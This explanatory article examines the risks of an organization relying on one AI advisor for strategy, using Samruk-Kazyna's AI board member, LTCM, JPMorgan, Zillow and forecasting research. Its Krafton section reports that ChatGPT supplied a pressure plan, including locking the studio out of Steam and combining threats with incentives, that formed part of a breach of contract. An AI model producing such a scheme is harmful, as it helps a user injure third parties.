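# Risks of relying on a single AI advisor for an organization's strategic decisions

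## What it means to rely on one AI advisor for strategy

An AI advisor is an AI model that an organization consults for a recommendation or forecast, whether or not a person formally makes the decision. Companies, investment funds and governments use such models to draft and summarize documents, and increasingly also ask them whether to buy a competitor, enter a country, close a plant or change a policy. An organization relies on a single advisor when one model's view largely determines its decisions on such questions. This can happen because people adopt the model's answer in place of their own judgment, which is called deference, or because the other opinions they consider already derive from the same model. There can be good reasons for such reliance, since AI models now answer some strategic questions better than experienced managers do, but it changes how an organization goes wrong and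 how likely anyone is to notice.

### An AI system on a sovereign fund's board

Kazakhstan has an unusually formal example. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, holds some of the country's largest oil, mining, railway, telecoms and power companies. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) puts the fund's assets at $96 billion. On 26 September 2025 the government, the fund's sole shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of directors. The following week, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) presented SKAI as an independent digital director "with voting rights". Nurlan Zhakupov, who then ran the fund, called this a quantum leap, while Fergana, a regional news agency, asked whether it was a publicity stunt.

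SKAI uses Alem LLM, a language model from Kazakhstan, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own portfolio companies. Its source material consists of internal and external regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and the fund's other accumulated papers. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of SKAI's first meeting, also describes a system that can process market data in real time and generate recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. The account credits SKAI with accuracy and independence that reduce "the influence of human factors", but includes no test results.

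SKAI's recorded contribution to that meeting was modest. It reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would exceed the annual plan. The account includes no vote. It lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, but 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same months of 2024. That looks like a mistake, and an outsider cannot tell whether SKAI or the press office made it.

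Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI attended six of the seven meetings it could have attended in 2025, and that the board decides by simple majority. It does not break votes down by member, so it does not show whether SKAI has ever cast a vote or affected a result. SKAI's vote could matter when the board is closely split. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), puts the board at "eight people", including SKAI. If the seven human members split four to three in favor of a proposal, it passes on their votes alone, but if SKAI's vote counts and goes against it, the result is a four-four tie.

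Official descriptions of the seat also differ. The fund announced SKAI as an independent director, but *Board of Directors*, a page of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, names four independent directors and SKAI is not among them. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a section of the state railway company's draft Hong Kong listing document, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". On 1 December 2026, Kemelova reports, the government appointed a new head of the fund, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for a package of reforms within a month.

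### What makes a judgment strategic

Strategic judgment means choosing between courses of action that are hard to reverse, when the outcome is uncertain and slow to appear. An organization faces few such decisions of any one kind, and the result depends partly on how well it carries out its choice. In consumer credit scoring, by contrast, a large bank makes thousands of loans, can absorb the loss on any one of them, and learns within a year or two which borrowers stopped paying, so it can detect a poor scoring model from the default figures. A supermarket that forecasts demand for milk can check its forecast even sooner, because the sales figures arrive the next day.

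A furniture maker is deciding whether to build its first factory abroad. Construction might take two years, and it could be five years before anyone can tell whether the factory is profitable. Selling a half-built plant recovers only part of the cost. The company may never face the same decision again, so it has no set of similar cases to check its advisor against. Even ten cases would be weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin gets at least seven out of ten yes-or-no calls right about one time in six. The chance of getting at least seventy out of a hundred right that way is about 4 in 100,000.

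Execution makes it even harder to judge strategic advice by its results. If a company follows advice to build a factory and the factory loses money, the advice may have been bad, but the managers may also have hired the wrong people, or the exchange rate may have moved. If the company follows advice not to build, it never learns what the factory would have earned. Banks similarly don't see how rejected applicants would have repaid, but they can lend to a small random sample of them to find out, while companies don't build factories at random to test advice. Model-risk management, the practice banks use to check the models behind their decisions, therefore has less evidence to work with when the decision is strategic.

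### Degrees of reliance

Organizations differ in how much of a decision like this they hand over to an AI. The furniture maker might use an AI only to supply facts, such as wages, tariffs and the location of rival plants. It might write its own plan and ask the AI to criticize it. It might ask for a recommendation, which its directors then accept or override, meaning they choose to depart from it. Or it might let the AI's decision take effect without anyone's approval.

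Along this scale, the burden of argument shifts toward people who disagree with the AI. If the AI supplies a wage figure, staff can look it up. If it criticizes a plan but misses the main flaw, the plan stays as it was, although the people who wrote it may feel safer than they should. Once the AI has recommended building, a director needs a much stronger justification to oppose the recommendation than to agree with it. A board that approves every recommendation without reading it has in effect delegated the decision, even if its minutes describe it differently.

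A formal title can also make an organization seem to rely on an AI more than it does. SKAI holds a director's seat and, according to the announcement, a vote, which would place its role somewhere between recommending and deciding. But at its first meeting, it did the work of an analyst.

### What "single" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a single advisor is one model, and a flaw in that model can affect every decision it informs. A second model from the same supplier helps less than it seems to, because the two may share training data, training methods and the supplier's policies on what a model should answer. The supplier can also change or withdraw both models.

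A company that consults AI models from three suppliers may still send them all the same briefing. If the briefing asks whether to build a factory in Vietnam or Poland and omits the option of contracting an existing one, all three models will probably only compare Vietnam with Poland. Directors who read only that briefing are likely to miss the third option too. Dependence on a shared briefing is probably the easiest kind to overlook, because the list of advisors looks varied.

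As far as the fund has described it, SKAI is single in each of these senses, because it is one language model, hosted within the fund's own group, and reads largely the fund's own papers. Those papers may overstate the fund's performance. *Токаев раскритиковал бюрократию в «Самрук-Қазына»* (Garanin, 2026) reports that Tokayev cited a finding by the state's Supreme Audit Chamber that the fund had dropped unmet goals from its development plan. An AI system that read the amended plans and nothing else on the subject would find fewer failures than there were.

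Samruk-Kazyna is also deliberately concentrating its everyday AI use. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports more than 35 AI agents (digital assistants that carry out tasks on their own) in areas from procurement to investment. The fund is joining them in one platform and wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years, though it does not define "support". According to its *Annual Report 2025*, a single SKAI assistant is to be a "one-stop shop" for areas including risk management, finance and investments. That is convenient, but the people who propose an investment and the people whose job is to question its risks would then use the same assistant.

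Other organizations can come to rely on a single AI advisor without planning to. Suppose a strategy analyst at the furniture maker uses a chatbot to draft the case for the factory. The finance department pastes the draft into the same chatbot and asks which assumptions look weak. A lawyer uses it to list regulatory obstacles, and the evening before the meeting a director uploads the board papers to it and asks for questions to raise. Each of them believes they are adding a separate check, and the minutes will record that four people examined the plan and found it sound, even though all four relied on the same chatbot.

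No one at the company chose to rely on one advisor, and its software contracts may not show that it does, particularly if some of the four people used personal accounts. Anyone who later wants to know how many opinions informed the decision has to ask each person which model they used and what they typed into it.

### Three risks

Correlated error is the tendency of two or more judges to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. If four drivers going to the same place follow one navigation app whose map still shows a closed bridge, the app can send all of them to it. Four drivers relying on memory and paper maps might make more mistakes in total, but probably not all the same one, so at least one would probably arrive on time. Similarly, a model that overrates the savings from mergers will tend to overrate them in deal after deal. If competitors use the same model, or models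 that give similar answers, the error spreads across the industry, a condition known as monoculture.

Lost dissent is harder to see. A passenger in one of the cars grew up nearby and knows about the bridge. She keeps quiet because the app is usually right and she would look foolish if it were right again. Her knowledge is private information, which one member of a group has and the others, including the AI, do not. In an organization the loss can become permanent, because a company that stops asking its regional managers what they think may, after some years, no longer employ anyone who could object.

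Relying on one AI advisor can also make an organization overconfident. A navigation app shows an arrival time to the minute whether the route follows a familiar motorway or a mountain road in winter. Fluent, detailed advice from an AI model can similarly mislead a reader who mistakes precision for evidence. The harm comes when the organization acts on that confidence by committing more money, keeping less in reserve, or dropping its fallback plan.

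### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

An organization can check an advisor for overconfidence if the advisor attaches probabilities to its forecasts. Each forecast must be about an event that will clearly have happened or not by a given date, such as "the factory opens by 30 June 2028". An advisor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about seven in ten of the events it gives a 70% probability occur.

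The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. Here are two invented advisors, each with three forecasts about the furniture factory.

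| Event | Outcome | Advisor A | Squared gap | Advisor B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory opens on schedule | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Unit costs fall below those at home | 0 | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| A rival builds nearby | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.180** | | **0.302** |

Both advisors leaned the same way on every event, and B's forecasts were closer to the outcome on two of the three. B still scores worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, who would get 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the errors heavily penalizes confident misses. It also means that forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, but 0.30, which is worse, by claiming certainty.

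Calibration alone does not make an advisor useful. Suppose 30% of a company's expansion projects pay off. An advisor that gives every project a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but it doesn't help the company choose among them. A second advisor gives half of the projects a 50% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and those rates turn out to be correct. It is just as well calibrated, but it has a better Brier score of 0.17, and the company now knows which half is more likely to pay off.

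Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. B's miss on unit costs could be the one in twenty that a 95% forecast allows for. A bare recommendation is even harder to assess, because "build the factory" combines a forecast with a view of how much the company can afford to lose, and two companies that agree on the odds could reasonably choose differently. The forecast from SKAI's first board meeting was that purchases from domestic producers would "significantly" exceed the year's plan. Readers of the published account cannot score that forecast because the account gives neither a probability nor the plan's figure.

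## Four decisions that followed a model or a chatbot and went wrong

Organizations rarely publish the advice behind their strategic decisions, but it can become public after a large failure. When a fund nearly collapses, a bank loses billions or dismissed executives sue, investigators obtain spreadsheets, emails and chat messages, and can work out who knew what and when. Three of the cases below involve conventional statistical models. In the fourth, a chief executive consulted ChatGPT.

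A loss that follows bad advice may still have another cause. People can misuse a sound model, for instance by staking more on its estimates than they can afford to lose. Managers may also have such strong incentives to make a decision that they would have made it without a model. A more accurate model can prevent a loss caused by a wrong forecast, but it does little for a company whose managers have already decided what they want.

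### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. Its partners included well-known bond traders and two economists, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. Many of its bets were convergence trades. If two similar bonds had slightly different prices, the fund bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one, and profited if the gap closed. Such gaps are small, so the fund borrowed heavily to earn a worthwhile return. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, put the fund's return after fees at about 40% in 1995 and 1996, and slightly under 20% in 1997.

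At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors. That cut the fund's capital to $4.8 billion, but its managers apparently kept their positions as large as before. The working group, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, compared that capital with the fund's assets in August 1998, which exceeded $125 billion, a ratio of more than 25 to 1. At that ratio, a net loss of 4% on the assets wipes out the capital. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion, the ratio would have been about 17 to 1.

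LTCM's risk models made this look safe. The firm said that the fund was about as risky as investing in the S&P 500 share index without borrowed money, and that its returns were almost unrelated to share prices. But models of this kind used data from relatively calm periods. They also assumed that different markets would rarely move against the fund at the same time, and that the fund could reduce its positions quickly without losing much more.

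On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest assets, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider in many markets at once. The fund traded in North America, Europe and Asia, but much of its portfolio amounted to the same bet that these gaps would narrow. It lost $1.8 billion in August and ended the month with $2.3 billion. On 23 September, fourteen firms that had traded with LTCM or lent to it agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. LTCM had returned three-quarters of that amount to investors nine months earlier.

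The inquiry found little sign of doubt among the people who could have restrained the fund. Investors and lenders accepted minimal information because of the partners' reputation, the fund's past returns and the business it brought them. Lenders held collateral against what LTCM owed them at the time. This may have reassured them too much, because the collateral generally did not cover what LTCM might owe after a sharp move in prices. The US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* adds that examiners found the weaknesses in banks' and brokers' credit controls when they checked them after the near-collapse. Until then, the only real limit on the fund's borrowing was its managers' judgment.

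The working group found that other firms also lost far more than their models had indicated was likely, and that some lenders may have had models that made LTCM look as safe as it claimed to be. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed LTCM's partners and other traders, argued in *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage* (2003) that so many firms had imitated LTCM's trades that they effectively held one enormous portfolio between them. When some of them had to sell, prices moved against all the others. No firm could have seen this danger in its records of past prices, because the imitation was changing how prices behaved.

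The models were therefore wrong, but they did not determine how much LTCM borrowed. Returning the $2.7 billion was a choice, and a more cautious firm could have used the same estimates and left itself a wider margin for error. LTCM's managers also had an incentive to borrow, since more leverage meant higher returns and fees on each dollar of capital. Incentives probably don't explain everything, though, because the partners had large stakes in the fund and lost most of them, which suggests they believed their estimates.

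### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, 2012

The Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the face value of these positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

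One of the bank's main measures of the danger was value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated chance of exceeding over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR doesn't show how much more. Banks set limits on VaR, and a trading desk that goes over its limit is supposed to cut its positions or ask for an exception.

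In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. Senior managers approved a temporary increase after hearing that a new model would soon lower the CIO's VaR. At the end of the month the bank switched to that model, and the CIO's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes Senate findings that the model's developer also operated it, and that it depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day.

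*The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post that quotes the report of the bank's own task force, describes how this worked. Staff copied figures from one spreadsheet and pasted them into the next. One of the spreadsheets also contained an error in a formula for the relative change in a default rate. The developer had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

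- Intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)
- Actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5%, while the actual one gives 4.8%. The actual formula always gives half the correct result, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The task force concluded that the error probably lowered the VaR, but could not establish by how much. The error may not have caused the whole overnight drop, since the new model differed from the old one in other ways too.

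The bank had a Model Review Group whose job was to catch such problems. Its reviewers had the expertise for what bankers call effective challenge, and they noticed the manual copying and some other weaknesses. They approved the model anyway and asked for later improvements, including automation. After the losses, the group discovered that nobody had automated the model. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had hurried the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

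Another warning in the bank's own figures came from a different risk measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In February 2012 the estimate was $6.3 billion. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* reports that a key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The eventual loss was more than $6 billion, though the closeness is partly luck, because the traders kept adding to their positions after February. The estimate was useful at the time because it differed so widely from the new VaR, and someone should have found out why before the portfolio grew any further.

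In May the bank returned to the old model, and its estimate of the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* quotes the bank's explanation that it had no duty to disclose the January change earlier because the change was "interim". In July, JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems had been poor. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had misled investors and regulators.

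A VaR calculated without the spreadsheet error might not have prevented the loss. The model did not choose the trades, and its low figure mattered mainly because it brought the CIO back within a limit. Without it, the traders would have needed another exception, and they had just received one. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, so one more breach probably would not have stopped them. Management also wanted to reduce the capital that regulators required the bank to hold, and a lower VaR helped with that.

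### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, the most visited property website in the US, began buying homes in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business made cash offers to owners, did light repairs and resold the homes. Profit margins were thin, so the business depended on forecasting what a house would sell for three to six months later. It also depended on volume, and in 2019 Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, set a goal of buying 5,000 homes a month within three to five years.

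In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November, it told shareholders that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax that year.

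In the letter, Zillow said it had unintentionally paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. In the second quarter, homes had sold for more than predicted, and Zillow had made almost 6% on them, before interest. For the fourth quarter, it expected to lose 5% to 7%. Barton did not rule out a better model, but concluded that errors of this size made the business too volatile to expand. A company can absorb such errors on a few hundred homes, but may not be able to on billions of dollars' worth.

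A company that uses a model to buy homes also has to account for sellers choosing whether to accept its offers. Suppose ten houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values five at $420,000 and five at $380,000, so its average error is zero. If the company offers what the model predicts and owners have a good idea of the true value, only the five overvalued houses will sell, and the company will lose $20,000 on each. The owners are using private information that the model does not have, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor. Zillow's staff inspected homes before buying, which would have reduced this problem without removing it.

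It is less clear whether Zillow's staff tried to correct the model. Will Parker and Konrad Putzier reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 2021 that executives, anxious to catch up with a rival, had pushed the unit to buy more homes, and that it did so by offering well above what its algorithms and analysts had estimated the homes were worth. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar allegations, and in December 2022 a federal judge in Seattle let part of their case proceed. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish them. In its letter, Zillow attributed the losses to forecasting and did not discuss such overrides.

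If the forecasts alone were to blame, Zillow trusted its model too much. If the newspaper's account is right, managers overrode the model in the direction that suited their growth target, and some of the loss came from trusting it too little. Both problems could have contributed, and the public record does not show how much each did.

The record of Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, does not settle the matter either. Opendoor kept buying homes through the autumn of 2021, which suggests that Zillow's problems were partly its own. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 after mortgage rates rose, and holding thousands of homes while prices fall is expensive whichever model was used to choose them.

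### Krafton and ChatGPT, 2025

Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the US studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500 million. It also promised the sellers an earnout, a further payment that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, with a maximum payment of $250 million at about $150 million in revenue. The contract left operations, including release dates, to the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill. Krafton could dismiss them only for specified kinds of serious misconduct.

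In the spring of 2025 the studio was preparing for the August release of an early version of *Subnautica 2*, the sequel to its biggest hit. Krafton's finance staff projected that the release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. They valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and thought Krafton had overpaid. He feared paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

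What happened next is unusually well documented because the sellers sued and the case went to trial in Delaware. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) drew on internal messages and the testimony of the people involved, which show that Kim heard objections from his own colleagues before he turned to an AI. Krafton's creative director favored releasing the early version that year. Maria Park, the head of corporate development and Krafton's main link with the studio, told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape and that this could matter in a lawsuit. On 2 June she warned him that even if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, it would very probably still have to pay the earnout if the game sold well. She wrote that dismissing them would achieve little beyond punishment and would expose the company to a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

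Kim then consulted ChatGPT. By his own account to Park, it answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to her that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around", but did not drop the idea. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also obtained from the chatbot a strategy for the case in which no deal was possible. Among other things, it recommended that Krafton:

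- present the dispute publicly as a matter of quality and fans' trust
- lock down access to the game's code and to Steam, the online store where most PC players would buy it
- prepare legal arguments, keep records of all communications and seek outside advice
- combine threats with incentives, so that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise

Krafton followed most of this advice within a month. It sent the founders a legal letter and posted a message on the studio's website falsely stating that they were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It also blocked the studio's access to Steam. When negotiations stalled, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, suggested to Kim that a takeover might be easier. "Set a date," Kim replied. On 1 July Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders. The only reason it gave was that they planned to release the game too early.

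By the time of the trial, Krafton had dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly stepped back from their jobs and that all three had downloaded company files. Will rejected both arguments in March 2026. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles, and the three had downloaded the files to protect the studio's work. The downloading was wrong but not dishonest in the sense that the contract required. She ruled that Krafton had breached the contract, restored Gill as the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by 258 days. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. Its content is known only because he had described it to Park.

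The game came out on 14 May 2026. It sold around 4 million copies within about two weeks, according to the Express Tribune's *Subnautica 2's strong sales have triggered reported $250m earnout payment obligation* (2026). On 1 July, Krafton settled with the studio's leaders, as Holt (2026) reported in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*. According to PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out*, Gill said that all of the studio's staff would receive bonuses worth significantly more than under the original terms. Gill then left by mutual agreement.

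Krafton would probably have owed the earnout even without the scheme. The scheme added a year of conflict, legal costs, the departure of key staff and, if Gill's description is right, a larger payment. The nine-month delay may have reduced Krafton's sales, but it may also have given the studio time to improve the game.

ChatGPT's first answer still looks sound. It matched Park's warning, and nothing that happened later suggests Krafton had an easy way out. The strategy it produced afterwards was much worse advice, because locking the studio out of Steam became part of Krafton's breach. Will quotes the strategy's main points but not the request that led to it, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT also warned Kim that the plan might violate the contract. In any case, advice on how to apply pressure does not address whether applying it is wise.

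Kim used ChatGPT to pursue what he already wanted, rather than deferring to it in the ordinary sense. He rejected its assessment when he disliked it, just as he had rejected Park's. From the start, a delay could save Krafton up to $250 million, and Kim was considering dismissals before he consulted the chatbot. ChatGPT may have made it easier for him to continue after Park objected, by supplying a detailed plan that no one at Krafton had to write. But Yoon joined in readily, and might have drawn up a similar plan if Kim had asked.

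### What cases chosen for their failure can prove

None of this shows how often reliance on a model ends badly. These four cases are well known because they went wrong. No court examines a chief executive's chatbot conversations after a successful acquisition, and no Senate subcommittee interviews the staff of a trading desk that made a modest profit. An invented example shows how misleading a collection of failures can be. Suppose that 1,000 companies each make one large decision:

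| | Followed a model | Relied on managers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800 | 200 |
| Failures | 40 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 10% |

Companies that followed a model failed half as often as those that did not, even though two-thirds of the 60 failures followed a model. A writer who studies only the failures, and not the 940 decisions that turned out well, will miss this and may conclude that models are dangerous. The model may not be the reason for the lower failure rate, since companies that use models may differ from the others in size, experience or the kinds of decisions they face.

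Warnings raise the same difficulty. Someone objects to almost every large decision, including the good ones, and risk managers see alarming figures that really are garbage, so Park's message and the $6.3 billion estimate may have been harder to recognize as serious warnings than they seem in hindsight. Judging how much weight a warning deserves requires knowing how often similar warnings came before decisions that succeeded. LTCM illustrates the opposite bias, because someone collecting success stories in early 1997 could have included it as proof of what good models can do.

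Single cases are better at disproving reassuring assumptions. JPMorgan's case shows that expert reviewers do not always stop a badly built model, and LTCM's shows that a firm with famous economists can fail to notice when all its investments depend on the same thing. Dated messages can also reveal the order of events, which statistics often cannot. Kim received Park's warning before he asked for a plan, so ignorance of the risk does not explain his decision.

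### When people override statistical rules

To find out how often models do better than people, researchers need to compare their predictions over many cases, including the ones that turn out well. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the mid-twentieth century. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty of these studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). They covered questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, a simple statistical rule predicted at least as well as trained professionals.

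Later evidence has mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields, and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the method of analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. These results clearly favor rules, which are also usually cheaper, but they don't show that algorithms always beat experts.

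One reason for this is that a rule always gives the same answer to the same information, while a person's answer can depend on the time of day or the previous case. People also tend to give too much weight to vivid details. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude rules often do well. Adding up a few relevant factors, all weighted equally, often gives better predictions than an expert who has studied the same factors.

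People who see a rule's answer and correct it when they think it is wrong often make the results worse. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment in which clinicians and trainees used the results of a personality questionnaire to diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. They were right 62% of the time on average. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The clinicians and trainees improved when they could see the rule's answers, but they still did worse than if they had followed it every time.

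In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but those who made more exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. This suggests that they were relying more on bias or mistaken hunches than on useful knowledge about the applicants.

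Overrides do sometimes help. In Meehl's example, a rule predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the rule. But people think they have found such an exception far more often than they have. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, probably because staff made them for specific reasons, such as a planned promotion. Small ones often had no benefit or made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less reliable than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

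In three of the four failures, if *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of Zillow is correct, people overrode the model or chatbot. A JPMorgan risk manager dismissed a model's estimate that deserved attention, Kim rejected ChatGPT's first and better answer, and Zillow's managers raised offers above what their algorithms supported. Each override went in the direction that the people responsible for the decision would have preferred. A general policy of trusting human judgment over models would not have prevented these overrides and might have made them easier to defend.

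But the research on statistical rules mostly concerns repeated predictions about similar cases, such as which applicants will stay in a job. Strategic decisions rarely come with a record of similar cases, and neither Meehl's studies nor the later ones show that a rule or an AI model would make better strategic decisions than managers do.

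## Deciding whether the AI's judgment beats the judgment it would replace

It makes sense to defer to an AI advisor when its judgment is better than the judgment it would replace, which may not be very good. If a company's managers pick the better of two investments 55% of the time, an AI that picks it 65% of the time is worth following, even though it will be wrong about one time in three. The strongest evidence that AI models can outperform managers comes from a contest in which models and several hundred managers judged the same new ventures.

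### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Kickstarter is a website where inventors ask the public to fund products before they go on sale. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people which of 30 American technology projects raising money there in the fall of 2025 would raise the most. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the results. The researchers also posted the predictions in a public archive in advance, so they could not pick out the flattering ones later.

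An AI model summarized each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the amount raised so far. Each of 19 models then read the summaries in pairs and predicted which project would raise more. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, in case it favored whichever summary came first. This produced 870 comparisons per model, and each model's ranking ordered the projects by how often it picked them.

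The researchers recruited 346 managers online, all experienced in evaluating business options. Each manager made three of the same comparisons, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors, all current MBA students or recent graduates, ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without internet access.

The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The second was the number of pairs of projects each forecaster put in the right order. The third was the total raised by each forecaster's top five picks, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

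| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The paper also gives 60% for the best investor's pairs, but 67% fits that investor's rank correlation better. The 19 models averaged 0.51, so a company that picked one at random could have expected to do slightly better than the best investor.

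With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily arise by chance, so neither the managers' ranking nor the weakest investor's showed clear skill. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). But a company could hardly have known beforehand which investor to trust, since all three had relevant training and experience, and one of them still did no better than chance.

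In the last column of the table, unlike in the others, the managers' combined ranking did about as well as the top models, mostly because of two products. A control ring for heavy keyboard users raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together 78% of what the top five raised. Any forecaster who put both in their top five scored at least 78%, while missing either one limited the score to about 66%. The managers' combined top five included both, but each of the investors missed at least one. Someone who can back only a few ventures cares most about finding winners like these, but two products are too few to show who is better at it.

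### The augmentation trap

Combining the AI's ranking with a person's, as a cautious board might want to do, made it less accurate in this contest. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, below Gemini's own 0.74. Combining the three best models gave about 0.69, and larger groups of models, people or both also did worse than Gemini alone. Only one pair of models beat it, with 0.77, and that difference could easily be chance. Averaging pulls a strong forecast toward a weaker one, so it helps only if their errors differ enough to make up for this.

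When an AI already makes much better decisions than the people checking it, their check may mostly add noise, even though people tend to assume it helps. Csaszar and colleagues call this the "augmentation trap". Much the same thing happened decades earlier with clinicians who could see a statistical rule's diagnosis and still did worse than the rule.

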